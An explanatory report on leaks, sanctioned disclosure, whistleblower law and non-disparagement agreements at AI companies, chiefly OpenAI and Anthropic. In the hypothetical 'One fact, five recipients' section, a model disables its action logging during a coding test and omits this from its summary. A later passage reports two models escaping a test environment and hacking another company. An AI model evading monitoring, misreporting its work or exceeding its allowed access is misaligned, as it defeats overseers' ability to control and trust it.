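# Leaks, sanctioned disclosure and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies

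## What separates a leak from a sanctioned disclosure?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep much of what they know about their own systems confidential. A sanctioned disclosure is the release of company information by someone the company has authorised, to a recipient and within limits it has approved. A leak is the passing of confidential company information to an outsider without the company's permission. What an employee may reveal depends mostly on contracts and company policies, but whistleblower law also protects some reports of wrongdoing or danger by an organisation's current or former workers. The subject became controversial in 2024, when AI company staff complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning about risks, and again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute the reasons it gave.

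Employees matter here because most of the evidence about whether a new AI system is dangerous arises inside the company that built it. A developer trains and tests a model, and often uses it internally, before any outsider can try it. Staff see the failed tests and hear the arguments about whether a failure counts, while everyone else sees the finished product and whatever the company publishes. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Whistleblower Network News reported, they wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society. That September, one of the signers, William Saunders, asked the US Senate for mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body (Saunders, 2024).

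California has since supplied some of the transparency. SB 53, a law on the most powerful models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. But developers write the summaries themselves, and a good deal remains unpublished. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees receive each of the company's risk reports in full, ordinary staff receive a lightly redacted copy, and the public receives a version from which Anthropic may cut trade secrets, details of training and anything that others could exploit to cause harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on a copy of one such report that had five passages missing from the public version for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

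Companies can rely on contracts and trade-secret law to keep information from getting out. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information, among other kinds, that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, facts an employee has memorised can qualify. An NDA can also cover information that is not a trade secret, such as the date of an internal meeting, which may be worth nothing to a competitor.

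### Two separate questions

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law prohibits retaliation because of the report's subject and recipient, whether or not the employer approved it. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming an employee because they made a report. An employer may still dismiss someone who has made a protected disclosure if it does so for an unrelated reason.

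| | The law protects the disclosure | The law gives it no whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| **The employer authorised it** | An engineer uses the company's internal reporting channel to tell a superior about a suspected breach of the law | An engineer answers an outside evaluator's questions on the company's instructions |
| **The employer did not authorise it** | A safety researcher reports a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general | An engineer sends unpublished test results to a reporter |

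Under these definitions, an unapproved report to an attorney general is a lawful leak. A single email can make someone both a leaker and a whistleblower, though people often use the words as opposites, calling the disloyal leakers and the brave whistleblowers. The table also shows that an engineer who talks to an evaluator on instructions is protected only by the company's permission, so her protection lasts only as long as the company agrees that she stayed within it.

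### One fact, five recipients

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a large California developer is reading the log of a test in which a model had to repair faulty software. Partway through, the model switched off the program that was recording its actions. It then finished the repair and left this out of its closing summary. The test concerned programming and was not designed to check for such behavior.

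Suppose first that the company describes the episode in its published safety report. This disclosure is sanctioned, and the company chooses the wording, so it might say that a model interfered with logging in one run without explaining how. SB 53 lets a developer redact such documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. Our researcher may now discuss the published sentences with anyone, but the log behind them is still confidential. The company may also have to report the incident to the state. According to the text in AGORA, a reportable incident can include a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.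 Even if the company files a report, the public might not see it, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

An external evaluator, an outside organisation that a developer allows to examine its models or safety practices, can learn much more. It might read the log and question the researcher about it. The terms of access vary. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. In the highest, six people at METR have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design)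 stay off limits.

Under terms like these, the researcher may tell the evaluator that the model disabled its monitoring. If she also describes the architecture to explain why it could do so, she exceeds her permission and the sanctioned disclosure becomes a leak. The evaluator has duties too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers on an evaluation may see an unreleased model's output, and that staff refer to the model by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. An evaluator's employee who repeated the story at another company would also be leaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 gives evaluators no protection from retaliation.

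If the company does nothing, the researcher can write to the attorney general without anyone's permission. SB 53 forbids a developer to block or punish such a report by an employee whose responsibilities include the risk of critical safety incidents. Unlike the evaluator, however, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the fact reveals either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act's transparency rules. One disabled monitor in one programming test may not reveal such a danger, since the Act's threshold for catastrophe is more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. She would have a stronger case if the company had published a report claiming that its monitoring worked throughout, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

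Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* finds it unclear whether the Act means California's attorney general or the federal one to receive disclosures. California's seems much more likely, because another provision has the Attorney General pass employees' reports on to the federal government.

Trade secrets complicate the letter further. California's general whistleblower statute, which FindLaw reproduces, does not apply to employers' rules or actions that protect trade secret information. Federal law offers partial protection in the provisions that follow the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section. They give a person immunity from trade-secret liability for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A danger that breaks no law fits that wording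 poorly, so the researcher would do well to ask a lawyer before attaching the whole log.

A researcher who tells a reporter the same fact loses that protection, because neither of the two California statutes lists journalists among the protected recipients. The company can fire her for breaking its rules and sue her under the NDA, however much the public might want to know. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the signers of the 2024 letter asked companies not to punish staff who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". They sought this promise because the law offered no general right to disclose such information publicly.

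A rival company is the riskiest recipient for her. It is a federal crime to take or pass on a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or fifteen under a separate offence for people who intend to benefit a foreign government. A rival that knowingly receives the stolen secret also commits an offence. A warning to the press is less likely to meet the definition of this crime, although the NDA covers both kinds of disclosure. The risk also depends on what she discloses. The fact that a model switched off its monitor may be of little use to a competitor, but an account of how the monitor worked, or of the training that led to the behaviour, could save it months of work.

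### Opinions that give facts away

NDAs and trade-secret law restrict the sharing of information but not opinions, so non-disparagement clauses exist to restrict criticism as well. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024 because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, but that the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still bound him. He could therefore write that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly, but could not support that judgement with an unpublished test result without breaking his contract. This is awkward for any critic, because readers have to decide how far to trust the critic's judgement without seeing the evidence. Anthropic similarly allows the outside reviewers of its risk reports to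 publish any criticism they like, but not to reveal, for instance, a model's architecture, cost or size.

The line between a leak and a sanctioned disclosure is less clear than contracts suggest, because even a general remark can reveal confidential information. METR permits its staff to make specific points about developers from public evidence, but asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no company has a model anywhere near able to do some task. An outsider who said this would be giving an opinion, but when someone who tests unreleased models says it, it comes close to a report of the results. Denials are just as risky. If an evaluator truthfully says that she has no access to one company's new model, then declines to answer about the next company, the listener can guess that she has access to that company's model. METR's guidance also warns staff against betting on public prediction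 markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge, since a bet can reveal information.

In the invented case, the researcher who read the log comes close to disclosure if she says "I don't trust our monitoring" to someone who knows her job. The same remark from someone in the sales department would mean little.

### Thefts and accidents

Confidential information can also get out without any employee deciding to release it. An outsider broke into OpenAI's systems, and the company's leaders told staff and the board in April 2023. According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), they did not tell the public, on the grounds that the attack had not touched the data of users or partners, and they did not inform the FBI because they saw no threat to national security. Two people familiar with the matter later described the break-in to journalists,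 so although the break-in involved no leak by staff, the public seems to have learned of it through one.

Mistakes can expose confidential information without anyone intending a leak. METR (2026) reported that attackers probing its systems that May tried and failed to reach internal data through a network connection it had exposed by mistake. TIME published an article about Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus before the company had announced the model, then took the article down for a few hours. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* inferred from the article's timestamp that a time-zone mix-up was the cause. Anthropic's chief scientist had spoken to TIME on the record, so this looks like a sanctioned disclosure published early.

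An employee who accesses material unlawfully can be treated as an intruder, and the federal immunity for confidential reports does not excuse that access. A researcher who used a colleague's password to get the monitoring log could lawfully report it to the authorities and still be liable for how she obtained it.

### Permission that nobody wrote down

Permission is often harder to identify at work than in the cases so far. A manager may tell an employee in a corridor that it is fine to ask the evaluator about something, and six months later neither remembers the exact words. A team may swap drafts with outside researchers for years before anyone objects. A director may approve a conversation about one paper, and the conversation then moves on to another. Permission can also cover the right person and topic but not the channel, such as a private messaging app on a personal phone.

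The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 is partly about whether the company had authorised what they shared. One of them, Mikita Balesni, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a particular safety proposal with an outside researcher, and that he had removed company secrets from it before sharing it (the report ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, though this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers maintained that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". Both accounts could be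 partly true, because a written policy can be clear even when the people working under it, including managers, have long done something else.

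## What have AI companies' exit agreements forbidden?

Almost nobody outside OpenAI knew what its exit agreement contained until May 2024, because the people who signed it also promised to keep it secret. That month, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together had led the company's team on the long-term risks of AI, left. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) then reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose equity worth millions of dollars.

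### How an OpenAI exit worked

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, in units of the company that they earned over time under a schedule in their contracts. They thought of vested equity (the part they had already earned) much as they thought of last year's salary.

Departing employees with vested units received a letter requiring them to sign a general release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In a general release, an employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Companies commonly ask for one in exchange for severance pay that the employee would not otherwise get. Under the papers that former staff gave Vox, however, employees had to sign to keep equity they had already earned.

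The release also did much more than waive legal claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (Adam Scholl and a co-author, 2024) quotes its main clauses. Leavers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Because the list includes "disparaging" as well as "defamatory", a true statement could apparently break the promise. Leavers also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for all damages that a breach might cause the company, so a critical blog post could in principle have left its writer owing more than they owned.

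Another clause barred former employees from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. Scholl and his co-author took this to cover almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, thought it meant only that they must not steal the company's business relationships. Scholl and his co-author, who are not lawyers, conceded that he might be right.

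Departing employees had little time to get advice before signing. The letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases the documents expired after seven. When one person asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

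Not everyone who left OpenAI faced the threat of losing equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. A person who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, recalled signing a non-disparagement clause but had no equity to lose.

### Control over share sales

One former employee turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers and threatened that, if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". A tender offer is an organised sale in which investors buy shares from a company's staff. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so these sales were practically the only way to turn units into money. By shutting leavers out of them, OpenAI could leave people with millions of dollars on paper that they could not spend, while still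 truthfully saying that it had never taken anyone's equity.

Even former employees who signed had worse terms for selling their equity than current employees. OpenAI had held three tender rounds by June 2024, and in at least two of them former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current ones, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). At those limits and a constant price, someone with $12 million in units would need two rounds to sell everything as an employee but six after resigning. OpenAI aimed to hold about one round a year. Former employees who had joined competitors had to sell outside the official tender, and the exit papers let former employees take part in any sale only if they obeyed all company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

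Some of this had an ordinary business explanation. OpenAI told staff that it dealt with former employees separately to avoid delaying sales for current ones. It kept competitors' employees separate because the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender. In earlier rounds, that information had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that plenty of private companies kept similar discretion. OpenAI also said it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, whatever they had signed, but OpenAI decided who was eligible.

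Former staff found further risks in the founding documents of the holding company that managed their equity. One clause let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Another let it buy out former employees at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This alarmed people who had been required to declare to the US tax authority, each time they received equity units, that the units' fair market value was $0. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell for nothing.

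### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo faced the choice when he resigned in April 2024. His vested units made up about 85% of his family's net worth, by his rough estimate. News outlets later valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* uses the higher figure.

If he had signed, he would have kept the units on the condition that he never criticised OpenAI, and he could not have told anyone why he was silent. If he had later broken the agreement, he could still have lost the units. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he could expect to lose the units after 60 days. Even if OpenAI had let him keep them, it could have barred him from selling them.

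Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. His posts that April did not mention the agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had given up his equity rather than sign. The secrecy clause did not bind him because it applied only to people who had signed. He seems to have been the first to say publicly that refusing meant giving up equity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, concluded that nobody had known about the terms earlier because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That is slightly overstated, since several other former employees later reported that they had never signed, and OpenAI may not have offered the agreement to all of them.

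OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's first article, and a day later Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. By the company's account, Kokotajlo never lost his units, but he had made his decision before receiving that assurance, based on documents that said the opposite. The episode also helped bring together the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter that June.

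### What Altman knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later, Vox published a second report by Piper that made this harder to accept. The holding company's founding documents contained the 60-day rule, the power to wipe out a dismissed employee's holding and complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers. Altman's signature appeared three times on the signature page, dated 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

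The signatures prove that Altman approved the founding documents but not that he read the clauses, since chief executives do sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. AIWI therefore overstates the evidence when it recounts that Altman "had been aware" of the provisions. Still, when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. He told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. If so, OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the press did, yet the company seems to have written to former staff only after the second Vox report. On the day of that report, Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI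 Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

### What the release did and did not cover

In a memo on 23 May, which CNBC saw, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce their non-disparagement clauses or their non-solicitation clauses, which typically forbid leavers to recruit former colleagues or take away business. The standard paperwork for new leavers would no longer include a non-disparagement clause.

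OpenAI's release did not cover mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the departing employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that Sutskever was among the exceptions, and that the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic probably were too. The group is small, but the public would have particular reason to listen to its members.

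OpenAI also made different promises to different former employees. In some emails it wrote that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while in others it dropped only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. One recipient of the narrower version noticed that they still had to keep the agreement secret, and that announcing the release might break that promise. They asked the personnel department for permission to talk about it, and the department agreed. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed too, and pointed out that under the agreement's terms only a document signed by both parties could change it. She thought the legal status of an email from OpenAI alone was unclear. According to Piper, people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking.

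The memo left in place the confidentiality obligations that staff had agreed to on joining OpenAI, as well as the company's control over share sales. In late May a former employee asked in writing whether the company would ever exclude people from these sales or force them to sell, and had received no reply when CNBC published its report on 11 June. Another employee, who had just resigned, wrote on the company's internal chat that his trust in its leaders had been "completely broken".

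OpenAI reversed most of this later in June. It set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let competitors' employees sell in the official tenders and promised not to carry out forced buy-outs, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. Current employees would still come first if staff wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. The new rules appear to have held. Fortune (2024) noted that December that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he owned in the latest tender. Former employees also planned to take part in a sale of about $6 billion, according to Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. The last unequal treatment staff had complained about was that only current employees could donate equity to charity. In November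 2025 OpenAI invited both current and former employees to donate, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025).

None of these changes settled whether the original terms were lawful. OpenAI whistleblowers had raised that question with the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He did not know of Anthropic threatening anyone's vested equity.

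Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's memo, without announcing it. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them.

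The only agreement whose wording became public is the one Neel Nanda accepted when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. He quoted its terms in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. Each side promised to make no "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. McCandlish wrote in a second comment that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered confidential agreements, only that everyone could now talk about them.

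Nanda's terms were much milder than OpenAI's. He received a cash payment for agreeing and had no equity at risk, so refusing would have meant giving up only money he had not yet earned. The clause still allowed him to make disclosures protected by British employment law, report crimes to the police and report breaches to regulators. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

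One startup founder defended such clauses as routine, having found them in severance templates from an investor and a law firm. Dismissals are often bitter, and a company that publicly answers a former employee's accusations risks a lawsuit. That explains why a company would ban criticism better than it explains why it would keep the ban secret. A company has reason to hide the size of one employee's payment from others who leave later, but it could do so without hiding that it paid the employee not to criticize it.

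When Nanda asked, Anthropic released him from both clauses. He then mostly praised the company, although he worried about its willingness to advance the most capable models and thought it should have explained its policy more openly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a secret clause is concealing a fairly friendly opinion or a damning one. His agreement was mutual, and McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its obligations under such agreements, so others with similar terms may still have to ask to be released. Anthropic has not published how many people signed.

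### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

No exit papers from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI seem to have become public, so much less is known about their terms. One former OpenAI researcher who later worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, said they were under a time-limited non-solicitation clause there but had never been under a non-disparagement agreement anywhere. This person's contract may not be typical.

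The best comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It scores companies on whether they have publicly promised not to use confidentiality or non-disparagement terms to stop staff reporting safety problems. According to AIWI's summary of the January 2026 edition, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for an explicit promise, and OpenAI and Google received 7 each. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. A zero doesn't show whether a company silences departing staff, so Meta might have no non-disparagement clause or one as broad as OpenAI's old one.

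### Declaring oneself free to speak

To get around the secrecy, Scholl and his co-author listed more than 500 former OpenAI employees who might have signed non-disparagement clauses, including some in senior posts at the American and British AI safety institutes. They invited anyone not bound by such a clause to say so publicly. As more people did, silence from the rest would more strongly suggest that they were bound.

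They took the idea from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company deletes the statement, and readers can infer why. This is supposed to work because the US government has far less power to make people lie than to keep them quiet. One commenter doubted that private contracts have the same limit. If they don't, a future agreement could require departing employees to say they were free to speak when they weren't. But the commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI winning a lawsuit against someone for failing to lie.

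The proposal cleared up some individual cases. Three people on the original list came forward to say they had never signed, and the authors removed their names. But only five people had publicly reported a release, and the authors suspected that OpenAI had left many others out.

Piper disagreed. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had freed them. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, and she thought that anyone left out would probably have contacted her anonymously. Hilton suggested that so few had spoken up because some still worried about retaliation, while others did not want to criticise a former employer or be associated with a controversy.

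A former employee's silence is only weak evidence that they are under a clause unless almost everyone who is free says so, including people who see no reason to bother. Suppose that one former employee in twenty is still under a clause, and that nobody under a clause claims to be free. If one free person in a hundred says so, roughly the rate at which people had reported a release, then someone's silence raises the chance that they are under a clause from 5% to about 5.05%. If half of the free people spoke up, the chance would be 9.5%. It would pass 50% only if about nineteen in twenty did.

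The idea makes more sense for a small group with a particular duty to be open, such as people who evaluate or regulate OpenAI's models. The authors argued that nobody could trust an evaluator who might have secretly promised not to criticise the company. Hilton replied that such people rarely disparage companies as part of their job, and that some of them must give up their equity anyway. But he agreed that the agreements did more damage when the signer was prominent and credible.

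Barnes did not recall fear of financial penalties ever influencing her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to keep researchers quiet, as did the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics and their colleagues. A researcher who declares that they are free of a non-disparagement clause can still be subject to both.

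## What have insiders said in public, and what followed?

Most insiders who have publicly criticised AI companies since 2024 have given opinions or repeated facts that were already public, and very few have released anything confidential. Their criticism drew a lot of attention, but it is much harder to show that it changed company practices or the law.

### Leike and the missing computing power

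Jan Leike criticized OpenAI on X on 17 May 2024, the day after he left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI did not release former staff from their non-disparagement clauses until six days after his post, and it isn't clear whether he had signed one.

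Most of this was opinion, but Leike also made the factual claim that his team, Superalignment, had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Compute here means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Four days after Leike's posts, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave details that Leike had left out. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. One said that OpenAI had never defined the promise, which could have meant 5% a year or very little until the fourth year. If it meant very little until the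 fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team that May, though it could hardly keep it afterwards.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman had already replied to Leike on X, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024). He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then set out an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. The company moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike later joined Anthropic.

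### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

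The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those three recipients, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
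4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious because it would protect some leaks. The signers limited it by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. A company could have prevented many public disclosures by adopting the second principle, which calls for such a process.

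OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had announced the committee only a week before the letter. OpenAI's own directors and safety leaders ran the committee, so it was not the independent recipient of concerns that the signers wanted. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle in May, after Vox published its exit documents.

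### Letters to officials

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, two of the signers, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), then urged California's governor and legislative leaders to pass SB 1047. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and would have protected employees who warned the state attorney general of an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI had lobbied against it, pointing to federal efforts and warning that developers might leave the state.

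They made more specific allegations than the June letter had. They wrote that the release of GPT-4 in India had broken OpenAI's internal safety procedures, and that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. OpenAI had reportedly fired this colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking. The two men supported these allegations with links to published news articles. This was probably safer for them than revealing something new, but officials learned little they could not have read elsewhere. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

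In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than twenty other people in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's restructuring, which would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) also describes a brief that twelve former employees had asked to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company less than two weeks earlier. The signatories of the letter could argue from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its leaders' public statements, so they did not need confidential information.

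OpenAI responded that the restructuring would strengthen the nonprofit, and that the business would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group behind the letter pointed out that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and cited its discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Of the company decisions described here, this one came closest to what former staff had asked for. It probably helped that their letter went to officials whose approval OpenAI needed. But charities and labour groups had also been pressing California's attorney general, and Musk was suing, so it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed.

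### Hitzig's essay on advertising

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She objected to OpenAI introducing advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted that OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig predicted that the company would eventually abandon those rules, but she did not accuse it of having broken them. She could make that prediction without revealing anything confidential, because the advertising plan was public and the incentives followed from it. The essay doesn't seem to have changed the plan, but readers can check over the next few years whether she was right.

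### The petition to pace AI development

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, because competition pressures each company not to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

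akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, counted 1,134 signers on the first day. By September there were nearly 1,400, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*; one signer counted 1,386.

Unlike the people behind the earlier letters, these employees had their employers' support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment, Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Google gave Bloomberg a general statement that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary reported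 in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

Some signers, speaking in a personal capacity, went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies were very close to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. But 267 of the first day's signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though their bosses supported the petition. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have just wanted to avoid publicity.

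In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that staff at Anthropic did understand but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

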